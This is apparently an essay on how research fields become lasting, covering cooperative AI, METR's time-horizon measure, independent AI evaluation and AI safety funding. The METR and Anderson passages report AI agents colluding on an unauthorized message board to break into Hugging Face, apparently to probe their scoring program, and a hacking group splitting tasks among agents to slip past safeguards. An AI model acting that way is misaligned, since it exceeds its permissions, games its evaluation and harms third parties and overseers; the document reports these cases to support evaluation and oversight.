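Hammond et al. (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, set out the problem in a report for the foundation. They distinguish three kinds of failure by what the AI systems, or agents, are trying to do:

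- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal get in each other's way. Two delivery robots that meet in a corridor might keep stepping to the same side.
- Conflict: agents with different goals harm each other or bystanders. Two companies' purchasing agents might bid for the same scarce part until neither company can afford it.
- Collusion: agents cooperate when people need them to compete. Pricing programs at rival shops might learn that prices stay high if neither undercuts the other, though nobody told them to fix prices.

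Hammond et al. also name seven conditions that make such failures more likely. One is the commitment problem, in which two agents would both gain from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it. Another is selection pressure. If customers keep whichever negotiating agents win them the most, ruthless agents may spread even though no developer meant to build them. The others are unequal information, network effects, unstable dynamics, security weaknesses in groups of agents, and emergent agency, in which a group behaves as if it had goals that none of its members has.

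A developer who tests a single model can miss all of this. Will Anderson, a research strategist at the foundation, describes a hacking group that divided a campaign among several AI agents to get around their safeguards. One agent might check which machines on a network are switched on, and another might write a convincing e-mail from an IT department. Each task could look innocent if a safeguard checked it alone. Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents that are safe individually are often not safe as a group.

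The problem clearly spans several fields. Economists know about collusion, computer scientists know how to build networks of agents, and lawyers know who is liable when two parties cause harm together, but the agents in a dispute may belong to companies that have never dealt with each other. The foundation expects market forces to solve some of these problems and others to "fall through the gaps".

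### Working through existing disciplines

The first workshop on cooperative AI took place in 2020 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, before the Cooperative AI Foundation existed. The foundation planned to hold more workshops at existing conferences, including a conference on multi-agent systems, so it did not have to persuade researchers to attend a new conference that their departments had never heard of.

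The Cooperative AI Foundation's grants follow the same pattern. The earliest listed was $500,000, for 2021 to 2025, to help Vincent Conitzer set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon to work on decision theory and game theory for advanced AI. This work overlaps with agent foundations, and Carnegie Mellon hosted the 2026 conference on that subject. But Conitzer's students can earn their degrees in a computer science department, whereas Demski had to look for his next grant himself. A later grant, in the foundation's newer list, gave Eugene Vinitsky $150,974 to study how AI systems can adapt quickly and safely to new teammates.

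The foundation also supports people at the start of their careers. Its fellowship for doctoral students pays for travel and computing, and the highest-ranked fellows can receive up to $40,000 a year on top of their other income, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. It looks for students who are committed to the subject but whose universities are training them in something else, and it doesn't award degrees itself. It gives smaller sums to existing training programmes for AI safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* records $34,147 for two scholars at MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors.

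The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* reports that more than 65 students and young professionals attended that year's school. After the previous school, 74 percent said it had made them more motivated to work in cooperative AI, according to the foundation's *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*. This is weak evidence, because people who have just enjoyed a summer school are likely to feel motivated. The same document warns that many funded projects have not finished and that it is too early to judge their long-term effects.

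This approach has the same weakness as Santa Fe's. The foundation can make the subject respectable within a discipline, but if a researcher goes back to older questions when the grant ends, it can't make the department replace them.

### Signs that others will pay

The best evidence that work on groups of AI systems can continue without the foundation's money is a fund of up to $10 million announced in June 2026. The foundation announced it with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA (a British government agency for ambitious research), and Google's charitable arm supported it. Applicants could request up to $1 million each for projects such as building simulated markets to test agents or finding ways to monitor large numbers of agents after release.

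The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, which Schmidt Sciences runs, lists three papers that inspired it, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation. Its partners had therefore already written about the problem themselves. DeepMind's paper describes how very capable AI might first appear as a network of specialized systems, each less capable than the whole. ARIA's is about how agents could make contracts they can rely on without a middleman.

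It is harder to say how much of this interest the foundation caused. The announcement traces the ideas back through computer scientists' work on societies of agents from 1986, 1988 and 1995. Companies have also begun to sell AI agents that act for their customers, which would have made the subject urgent even without the foundation. The foundation also has ties to its partners. Allan Dafoe, who started FHI's governance programme, led early papers on cooperative AI and later joined DeepMind. Thore Graepel, who had also worked at DeepMind, became a trustee of the foundation in 2025.

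The fund's organizers expected to choose winners in autumn 2026. If many of the winners have never had a grant from the foundation, the subject has probably spread beyond the people the foundation paid to study it. Conitzer's laboratory is another test, because the grant that helped to set it up has run out. Other funders have contributed on a smaller scale. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a programme with the University of Cape Town, in which a local organization did most of the work and two other funds helped to pay.

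The foundation has recently become more involved in policy. It held a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, for 40 experts in law, ethics and technical research. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, published in September 2026, recommends that AI agents carry standard identification, as cars carry number plates, so that investigators can trace harm to an owner. It also recommends testing how agents interact with other agents and setting rules for reporting incidents. The foundation appointed its first chief executive that month (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*).

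Cooperative AI already has more independent support than agent foundations does, including both government and private money. It has workshops at established conferences, and universities train its researchers, although they usually take their degrees in computer science or economics. Its weakest source of support is paying users. Companies that sell agents will want them to work well with others, but a company may gain from an agent that exploits a rival's. Researchers share a list of problems, thanks partly to Hammond et al., but its seven risk factors are broad enough to cover several fields. Cooperative AI could easily remain part of the older study of multi-agent systems. The foundation needn't consider that a failure, since people would still be working on the problem.

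### METR and the measurement of AI models

The company that builds an AI model knows the most about it but also has the strongest reason to call it safe. METR, a nonprofit, tests what leading models can do, especially on long tasks they carry out without help. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after working at OpenAI, and became a separate organization in 2023. According to Transformer, METR's founder and several of its researchers also came from leading AI companies. In 2024 METR announced about $17 million in philanthropic support through the Audacious Project, a group of donors who jointly fund large projects.

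METR is best known for its time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of time. Its researchers first measure how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then give the same tasks to a model and fit a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a person time $t$, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

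where $\beta$ measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is exactly one half, so $h$ is the model's 50 percent time horizon. With an $h$ of 60 minutes and a $\beta$ of 1, the model would succeed at 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour ones. The time is always the person's. A model with a horizon of an hour may finish such a task in two minutes.

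METR's January 2026 post *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. The measure spread quickly because it expresses a technical score in terms a politician can understand. The UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have used it to describe the pace of progress, with doubling times of about four months.

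By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, the longest METR said its tasks could measure reliably. If a model does nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay experts to spend days or weeks on each one. The estimates also depend on the statistical method. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

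The time horizon has other limits that longer tasks would not remove. An assistant that fails half the time is of little use for work that nobody checks, and success on tidy tasks with clear scores may not carry over to office work with vague instructions. The time horizon also describes a single system, which is the limitation that the Cooperative AI Foundation complains about.

### The attack on Hugging Face

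In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the break-in on 26 August. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, covers what the agents did and why.

OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents, and each was supposed to work alone. METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the program that scored them worked, rather than to steal the test answers.

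Testing one of these agents by itself could have shown how good it was at hacking, but not that hundreds of agents would organize. That is why Anderson uses the attack as one of his main examples. The attack also gave METR a different kind of job. A time horizon is a forecast of sorts, made before anything has gone wrong, whereas this work was closer to reconstructing an air crash from the records.

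Air-crash investigators usually have a legal right to those records, but METR presumably depended on OpenAI for most of the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders examine an embarrassing failure, and the findings were unflattering. But a company with more to hide could have refused, leaving the public with only the company's account and whatever the victim could piece together.

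### The demand for outside evaluators

Governments were among the first outside users of this expertise. Christiano, who helped start the work in a nonprofit, is now head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the tested version had OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. This showed the institute what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards, but only OpenAI could switch them off. Tech Policy Press's *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* reports that such institutes are starting to develop tests for groups of agents.

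AI companies have paid for evaluations too. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropies in late 2023 to create the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million and supports research including independent tests, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A joint fund is better than a direct contract because no single company chooses its own examiner, but the companies together still decide whether the fund continues.

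In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and talk to the people who build it, which is much more useful than spending a few days with a finished product. But these are only promises, and a company that finds its evaluators slow or inconvenient can narrow their access or end the arrangement. It may be most tempted to do so when a rival is about to release something better.

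Laws create steadier demand for evaluators than pledges do, because a company can't withdraw from a law. An Illinois law requires independent audits from 2028, and California has provided for a registry of auditors. In Europe, a code of practice ties companies' safety commitments to the binding AI Act. A pledge might bring evaluators work next month, but a legal duty with a date makes it reasonable for them to hire and train people now for work they expect in two years.

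Companies could still satisfy an audit law while doing very little, as many hospitals did with their ethics committees. If the law lets companies choose their auditors and doesn't define an adequate test, the cheapest and least thorough auditors will win most of the contracts. A registry can help if the state removes auditors who do poor work, but one that only lists the firms that apply may make weak auditors look official.

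### Access and independence

METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models and free computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the companies still control access, which can affect the results. A company decides which version of a model the evaluator sees, how many days the evaluation can last, and whether the evaluator can read the model's reasoning or only its answers. The company may also ask to review the report before publication.

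If a company gives an evaluator one week with a model and the evaluator finds nothing dangerous, an honest report of that result can still mislead the public. Readers may conclude that the model is safe, when a month's work might have found a problem. The evaluator can partly fix this by listing what the company refused to provide, which gives readers a way to judge the result and makes refusals embarrassing for the company.

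An evaluator that depends on companies' goodwill also has to consider its future access. METR needs access to new models every few months, and only a handful of companies build them, so a harsh report about one company could leave METR with far fewer models to study. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests that this pressure has not silenced it, but that is one case in which the company cooperated, and we can't infer from it what would happen in a worse dispute. A government institute has more bargaining power, but it too has to ask for access unless the law gives it a right to test.

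The companies have a fair counterargument. Outsiders with full access to an unreleased model could leak it or help someone copy it, and a model with its safeguards switched off is dangerous if it reaches people who would misuse it. These risks justify vetting evaluators and having them work on secure premises, but not letting the company decide what they may publish, apart from details that would help an attacker.

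AI evaluation comes closest of the three subjects to having users who will pay for it year after year, whatever they think about human extinction. Several independent groups also work on it, in governments as well as nonprofits. Training for evaluators is growing fast but is mostly informal. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, which trains researchers for AI safety generally, rose about twentyfold in three years. Universities, however, have barely begun to offer degrees for evaluators. Evaluators publish many of their results on their own websites. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, another AI safety nonprofit, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is too slow when companies release new models so often.

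Evaluators broadly agree that they want to know what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold. They haven't yet agreed on standards for how much testing is enough, and auditors will need such standards before they can fail a company. If METR closed, the government institutes would continue to test models and Illinois would still require companies to be audited. But somebody else would have to write the harder tests now needed to measure models' time horizons, and an auditing firm whose clients only want to pass would have little reason to pay for them.

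## What separated lasting fields from schools

The institutes in the six histories worked in eight research areas. Only bioethics clearly became a lasting field after an institute set out to create it. Theoretical computer science is at least as secure, but it was already a field when the Simons Institute opened.

| Area (institute) | Independent funders and groups | Training | Venues | Paying users | Agreement on problems |
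|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity science (Santa Fe) | Yes | Summer schools, few degrees | Many | For its specialties | Weak |
| Bioethics (Hastings, Kennedy) | Yes | Its own degrees | Many | Medical schools, hospitals | Strong |
| Theoretical computer science (Simons) | Yes | Ordinary PhDs | Many | Mainly universities | Strong |
| Molecular nanotechnology (Foresight) | Few | Almost none | The institute's own | None | Among followers |
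| Existential risk (FHI) | Many groups, one main funder | Degrees in other subjects | Other fields' journals | For single topics | Partial |
| Agent foundations (MIRI) | Few, small | Little | One small conference series | None visible | Partial |
| Cooperative AI (its foundation) | Growing | Degrees in other subjects | Workshops at big conferences | Few so far | A broad list |
| AI evaluation (METR) | Yes, with governments | Mostly informal | Mostly websites | Governments, AI companies | On questions, not standards |

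People have offered at least six explanations for why some areas became lasting fields and others only schools: paying users, university training, a clearly stated problem, several funders, good relations with neighbouring disciplines, and eminent founders. The first four are close to being signs of a field themselves, so they can count as causes only if they came before the area had most of the other signs.

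### Users and university training

Bioethics is the best case for the view that outside users help a field last, because some of its users came early. In the mid-1970s, Congress and the courts already wanted answers to ethical questions about medicine, but hardly any medical schools required students to learn ethics, so most of the secure teaching jobs did not yet exist.

Complexity science had users too, but they could turn to economists or epidemiologists instead. Demand helps a new field only if older fields can't easily meet it. Early bioethics only narrowly satisfied this condition, since hospitals could have asked lawyers.

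Users can also be people who benefit from a set of ideas without hiring anyone. Neoliberalism began with a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938 and dominated economic policy in Britain and America by 1980. Muehlhauser suspects it succeeded mainly because its policies benefited big business and the wealthy, who could pay to spread them. He doubts that the same strategy would work as well for ideas without such beneficiaries. American environmentalism succeeded without them, but it could raise money from a mass membership, which few research areas could do. The Sierra Club alone grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985.

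A funder can also create some of the demand for a field. In the early 1980s the John A. Hartford Foundation decided to concentrate on geriatrics, the medical care of old people. It paid for research and training, and worked with its grantees to get questions on geriatrics into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject. Geriatrics already had journals, textbooks and societies, so this is evidence only that a funder can enlarge an existing field by creating demand.

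The case that university training helps a field last also rests mainly on bioethics. The Kennedy Institute was already training graduate students when the rest of the field was still small. Complexity science, by contrast, had money and meetings but few degrees.

Cognitive science is hard to classify as either a lasting field or a school. It combines psychology, linguistics, computer science, philosophy and other disciplines to study the mind. According to the overview *Cognitive science*, it acquired research centres, conferences and journals in the twenty years or so after 1956, with a lot of money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Universities teach it under its own name. Yet in *What happened to cognitive science?*, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) concluded from two measures of its publications and two of its institutions that it had never become a coherent field. They found that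 psychology had largely absorbed its research and that its degree programmes had no common curriculum.

In *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?’* (2019), McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues replied that the critics had used the wrong criteria and that research and teaching in cognitive science were both thriving. Núñez's group answered this and ten other commentaries in *For the Sciences They Are A‐Changin’* (2020), arguing that several disciplines still work side by side in cognitive science and have not merged. Some people in the field share this worry, including Goldrick, who in *Enhancing CogSci training to strengthen our field* (2025) blamed programmes that train students in a single discipline.

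The two sides are partly answering different questions. Núñez and his colleagues show that degrees don't guarantee a shared set of problems. But cognitive science doesn't depend on any one institute, and it seems too dispersed to call a school. Degrees seem to help an area last even when they don't unify it.

### Clear problems and friendly neighbours

A clearly stated problem makes a field less dependent on its institutes. Theorists anywhere can work on P versus NP, for example, without asking anyone at Berkeley what the question means. Fields with vague problems depend more on their institutes. The historical essay *What was/is “Cognitive Science” (CS)?* describes how the founders of cognitive science could not agree on the meanings of key terms, and complexity scientists have had similar trouble agreeing on what "complexity" means.

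Molecular nanotechnology counts strongly against this explanation. The Foresight Institute's prize specified which devices a winner had to build, and nobody built them. Researchers in agent foundations also had precise problems, and solved one with logical induction, but the field has stayed very small. Bioethics covers a wide range of problems, from brain death to the cost of health care, but many of them arose as particular decisions that somebody had to make, such as whether to turn off a respirator. Having such decisions to make seems to matter more than having a narrow subject.

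Good relations with neighbouring fields do not seem to have decided which fields lasted, although the quarrel between Drexler's followers and the chemists makes them look important. Law and economics flourished even though Posner insulted much of the legal profession. Bioethics lasted too, though bioethicists annoyed many doctors, whose main association opposed hospital ethics committees for years. The Santa Fe Institute got on well with physics departments but got hardly any posts in complexity from them.

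A hostile discipline probably does the most damage when it controls something the new field can't get elsewhere. Drexler needed laboratories, which chemists ran. Doctors ran the hospitals, but courts and legislators could overrule them.

### Funders and founders

MIRI's decision to abandon agent foundations is the clearest example in these histories of the danger of relying on one funding source. Existential risk studies faces the same danger on a larger scale.

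But one funder can be enough to start a field. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, a network of donors, the Rockefeller Foundation established molecular biology "almost singlehandedly". The Olin Foundation was by far the largest funder of law and economics for decades. Molecular biology escaped dependence on Rockefeller because other money arrived in time. The Rockefeller Archive Center reports that government and industry were funding it on a larger scale by the 1950s, when Warren Weaver himself was urging the foundation to move on to agriculture. Having several funders therefore seems to matter more for a field's survival than for its start.

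Eminent founders help an institute to open. The Santa Fe Institute's Nobel laureates helped it win federal money before it had results, but they couldn't make complexity a discipline. Callahan and Gaylin had no such standing, yet bioethics became a discipline. Quantum computing is better evidence that prestige helps a field grow. The physicist Richard Feynman spoke about it at an early conference and probably drew in other scientists. But most of the interest came more than a decade later, in 1994, when Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that could break widely used codes.

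### Ten technology fields

With only one clear success among the eight areas, it helps to look at more fields. Snodin and Megan Kinniment compared ten that each try to develop a technology:

- artificial intelligence
- fusion power
- quantum computing
- RNA vaccines
- solid-state batteries
- genetic circuits
- DNA nanotechnology
- clean meat, which people grow from animal cells
- atomically precise manufacturing, which is Drexler's kind of nanotechnology
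- "strategies for engineered negligible senescence", a programme to repair the damage of ageing

They called a field self-sustaining once it could attract money and people without relying on a small group. For each field, they recorded a yes or no for each of 29 factors in every year, usually from 1920 to 2020. For instance, "risk-tolerant funding" became a yes when funders who accepted the chance of failure were spending a total of more than $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars. They also judged when someone first deliberately worked on the technology and when the field became self-sustaining.

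Eight of the fields did so, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years. With eight values, the median is halfway between the fourth and the fifth, so it is

$$\frac{17+19}{2}=18 \text{ years}.$$

The mean of the same eight is 23.5 years, because clean meat took so long. Both figures leave out atomically precise manufacturing and the ageing programme, which had gone 31 and 40 years without becoming self-sustaining. Snodin therefore also used a Kaplan-Meier estimate, which includes unfinished cases for as long as they have been observed. This raised the mean to 31 years.

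The higher figure depends heavily on clean meat. Seven of the ten fields had succeeded by 26 years, leaving 30 percent, and the next success, clean meat, came 37 years later. That gap adds $0.3 \times 37$, or about 11 years, to the mean. Because clean meat was the only field left in the count by then, the estimate in effect assumes that all ten would succeed within 63 years, though nobody knows whether the two failures ever will.

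In the 20 years before a field became self-sustaining, funders usually became willing to accept risk, a few researchers got to know each other, and somebody produced practical designs and early prototypes. Often a high-profile paper also appeared, people began to think that progress was possible and would matter, and somebody with money or power came to want the technology. In five of the eight fields, better fabrication methods had arrived roughly 10 to 25 years beforehand.

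Prototypes had the most consistent record. In all eight fields, the first prototype appeared after work on the technology had begun and by the year the field became self-sustaining. Funding and contact between researchers are less informative, because a field could hardly sustain itself without them.

Most of the eight had no prestigious advocate, no commercial products yet, no international competition and no idea that easily captured the public's imagination. Governments' belief in a technology's importance didn't seem necessary either. The lack of products is a problem for the explanation that fields last because they have paying users, though a government that funds fusion research for strategic reasons is in a sense buying something. Snodin adds that some of these factors may be rare only because they are hard to bring about, and could still help a lot.

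The two fields that failed had received risk-tolerant funding for a decade or more. They lacked prototypes and faced opposition from mainstream scientists, whereas all eight successful fields had prototypes and faced no such opposition when they became self-sustaining. Two things weaken this as evidence that good relations with mainstream scientists help a field last. One of the failures, Drexler's nanotechnology, is the case that first made Muehlhauser suspect that bad relations hurt a field. The lack of prototypes may also have caused some of the opposition, since scientists have better reason to oppose a technology if nobody can show them even a crude version. In DNA nanotechnology, Seeman worked largely alone for about 20 years, but he kept making things that other researchers could examine, and many groups joined him once the tools were good enough.

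The total number of yeses was also a rough guide to whether a field would become self-sustaining in the following year. A field with fewer than 13 was unlikely to, and one with more than 20 had a fair chance. Snodin takes this as slight evidence against the idea that one well-chosen intervention founds a field.

The data are limited because one person coded each field, mostly from Wikipedia and web searches. This usually took 10 to 20 hours, though only five or six for two fields they already knew well. The same person also chose the year when the field became self-sustaining, and may have preferred a year when several factors had just changed. Snodin tested for this and found a suspiciously close match in exactly the chosen years, though real turning points such as Shor's algorithm could also explain it. When the coder found no evidence for a factor, they often marked it absent, which favours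 fields with well-documented histories.

There were also far more factors than successes, so some factors would have lined up with success by chance. Snodin's simulations suggest that chance doesn't explain the whole pattern. The relationship between the number of yeses and success also held up when he left out three fields at random. But he makes no causal claim and suggests treating the results as facts about these ten fields, which he and Kinniment chose partly because they knew of them or could easily read about them.

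### The obvious methods

Muehlhauser mainly concluded from his case studies that most of the obvious ways to build a field have been tried and often work. For academic research he lists workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centres and calls for proposals. Institutes for complexity science and molecular nanotechnology held workshops and conferences for decades, yet neither field did well. These two failures don't refute his conclusion, since he says only that the methods "often" work, but without a failure rate it can't explain them either.

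His list is more useful if it separates meetings from professorships and courses, which commit a university to the subject. The Santa Fe and Foresight institutes relied on meetings, while the funders of bioethics and of law and economics paid for both meetings and university programmes. Centres are harder to classify, since many of those for complexity science offered neither degrees nor permanent jobs.

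The conservative legal movement, which Muehlhauser describes from Teles's history, allows a rare comparison of two methods with similar goals and donors. Conservative donors first paid for regional public-interest law firms. These firms became close to local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever a regulation helped their own companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticized almost the whole effort in a report for the Scaife Foundation. He wanted organizations that specialized in particular issues, depended less on business and competed with liberals in the universities. Many donors followed his advice, and two newer law firms brought a series of important cases to the Supreme Court, which none of the earlier firms had done.

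This suggests that the choice of method matters even when money is plentiful. But conservative lawyers were also revising their ideas in those years, so the new methods may not be the only reason for their success, and winning cases is different from founding a research field. Teles warned against copying the movement's organizations, because the best of them were responses to particular weaknesses. His warning also applies to the Santa Fe Institute's imitators, who often copied its lack of laboratories along with its workshops.

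### What the sample hides

A study of institutes leaves out fields that grew without one. Between 1933 and 1951, the Rockefeller Foundation built up molecular biology mostly through grants to existing laboratories, including large ones to Caltech and the universities of Copenhagen and Uppsala. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Weaver and his staff looked for researchers whose work already crossed disciplines and persuaded them to apply the tools of physics and chemistry to biological questions. Targeted grants also cost less than endowing institutions, which mattered during the Depression.

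The funded laboratories already belonged to universities with students and permanent posts, so molecular biology started with much of what Santa Fe never managed to get. Two other foundations later took a similar approach to cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour. Pennisi reported in *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* that the foundations had put up $12 million and that more than a dozen universities were competing for six grants of $1.2 million. Creating an institute is therefore one way to found a field, and perhaps not the usual one.

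Institutes that failed early are also missing from the evidence. Snodin found it hard to identify fields that had made some progress and then stalled, and harder to get data on them. Muehlhauser picked his cases partly because good sources existed, and few people write long histories of institutes that closed within a few years. If 40 institutes ran summer schools, but only four founded fields and nobody recorded the history of the other 36, a researcher would find a summer school in every documented case and might conclude that summer schools work, even though 90% of the institutes that ran them had failed.

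The missing cases probably distort the evidence on eminent founders in the opposite direction. Journalists and sociologists write about an institute full of Nobel laureates when it falls short, but hardly anyone notices when an institute run by unknown people does. The histories therefore include the failures of famous founders but few of those of obscure ones, which makes fame look less useful than it may be. Snodin's finding has the same limit, because it shows that fields can succeed without a prestigious advocate but not how many failed for lack of one.

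A better study would start from a list made before anyone knew the results, such as every new research centre that a large foundation paid for in one decade. Researchers could then check which centres still existed 30 years later, where their staff had gone, and whether universities taught the subject. Even a list of 50 would give a failure rate, which none of the present studies can provide.

### Which explanations hold up

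The best-supported explanation is that lasting fields had outside users, though the evidence is only moderately strong because so much of it comes from bioethics. The explanation applies to users who need the new expertise itself and can't easily get it from an older profession. These users don't always have to be paying customers, since most technology fields in Snodin's sample became self-sustaining before there was anything to sell. Governments or donors who want the eventual result can take the place of customers for a long time.

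The evidence that university training helps fields last is stronger than the evidence that it helps them begin. Universities trained people in molecular biology, bioethics, and law and economics early on, while most areas that still look like schools or platforms lack degrees of their own. Cognitive science shows that university training doesn't guarantee agreement within a field.

Good relations with neighbouring disciplines matter mainly when those disciplines control equipment or jobs that are unavailable elsewhere. Having several funders protects a field once it exists. There is little evidence that a narrow problem alone explains why a field lasts. The same is true of eminent founders, although any conclusion about them is uncertain because failed attempts are missing from the evidence.

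Snodin's data also suggest a seventh explanation, that a field needs an early result outsiders can examine or use. In technology this means a prototype. The Belmont Report may have served the same purpose in bioethics, since officials could apply its principles without training in philosophy. This would also explain why having clear problems did so little to help molecular nanotechnology and agent foundations, which offered outsiders almost nothing to use. But this explanation came from looking at these data, so it needs to be tested on other fields.

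AI evaluation could show whether a field can last without much university training, since it has usable results and outside users but hardly any such training. If it is still growing in the 2040s without degrees of its own, university training will look less important than the history of bioethics suggests.

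## Choices for an organization that takes on a neglected AI safety problem

Callahan could study new problems of medical ethics in a library, and complexity scientists needed only cheap computers, but people who want to study the most capable AI systems need the cooperation of the few companies that build them. Training such a system in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips, according to Transformer, and the average doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

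The lesson that a lasting field needs its own university training is weaker for AI safety. Universities could teach bioethicists most of what they needed and then offer many of them jobs. But a doctoral student in AI safety may never work with the systems she wants to make safe, and a company can easily outbid her university when she graduates. The lesson about outside users is also harder to apply. AI companies use safety research, but they also compete for the researchers and are the subject of much of the research, so an organization may have to judge the customer most able to pay for its work.

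Nonprofit work on AI safety depends heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026 (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports MIRI, recommended about $34 million for 89 organizations in 2025, most of it for AI (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*). That is about a tenth of Coefficient Giving's total that year.

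The Rockefeller Foundation could safely start molecular biology almost alone because government and industry later took over. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so the next large donors will probably be people who got rich from AI. Anthropic went public in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares was worth $112 billion at that price, but many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring.

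Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued before the listing that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on the value of those companies. This applies to future donations, since most of Coefficient Giving's present money comes from Facebook. If Stan is right, having several funders will protect AI safety less than it protected older fields, because a fall in AI share prices could shrink many donors' fortunes at once, just when the companies are trying to cut spending on their own safety teams.

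The precedents also took longer than many AI safety researchers think they have. In Snodin's sample, the technologies that became self-sustaining fields took a median of 18 years. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, but is uncertain and considers most of the work worthwhile even if the transformation takes longer. A student who starts a doctorate now might need six years to finish. On the shortest forecasts, training new researchers is therefore close to useless, and an organization should produce something that others can use soon. But one researcher in MIRI's 2023 poll forecast that human-level AI was 52 years away. If that is closer to the truth, an organization that trained nobody will have repeated Santa Fe's mistake.

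### A thousand people

The AI safety field has grown quickly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count based on organizations' websites, estimates that about 400 people worked in it full-time in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The number doing technical research doubled to 600, while the number in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. Gertler, writing for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a similar total for 2025 and says the field had a few dozen people in 2017.

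These figures are rough. The count lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. A university researcher commented that the count covers people at AI safety organizations and misses many who do the same research in ordinary departments. Gertler also reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from one training organization, BlueDot Impact, now have full-time jobs in AI safety. One organization is unlikely to have taught almost everybody in the field, so probably either the total is too low or BlueDot defines a safety job more loosely.

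Growth is weak evidence that AI safety is a field, because a school of thought can also recruit people. It would be better evidence if the new people argued with outsiders and got work from them.

### Who writes with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examines how often safety researchers work with researchers in AI ethics, who mostly study present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller presented it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and filtered them by keyword and then with a language model, which left 6,442 relevant papers by 20,690 authors.

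Each paper got a score of

$$s = \frac{k_S}{k_S + k_E},$$

where $k_S$ and $k_E$ are the numbers of safety and ethics keywords it matched. A score of 1 made it a pure safety paper, a score of 0 a pure ethics paper, and anything between was mixed. Authors got their labels from their papers in the same way. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics.

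The labels guarantee some of this separation, so the two communities may be less closed than they sound. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, that paper would change the label of at least one of them, so no such pair can exist. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't solve the problem, because shuffled labels no longer depend on shared papers as the real ones do. Also, 51 percent of the 4,564 authors were mixed, which would be surprising if the two communities hardly overlapped.

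According to the study's abstract, 5 percent of papers provide more than 85 percent of the connections between safety and ethics, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the two communities. With shuffled labels the figure was still 86.4 percent, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people link everyone else.

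The distance between authors is better evidence. Only 16.9 percent of pairs of safety and ethics authors were linked by five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling. The gap is noticeable but modest, and the labels may account for part of it. The study can't show whether safety researchers are cut off from the rest of computer science, because it left out every paper on other subjects.

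### Friends, funders and peer review

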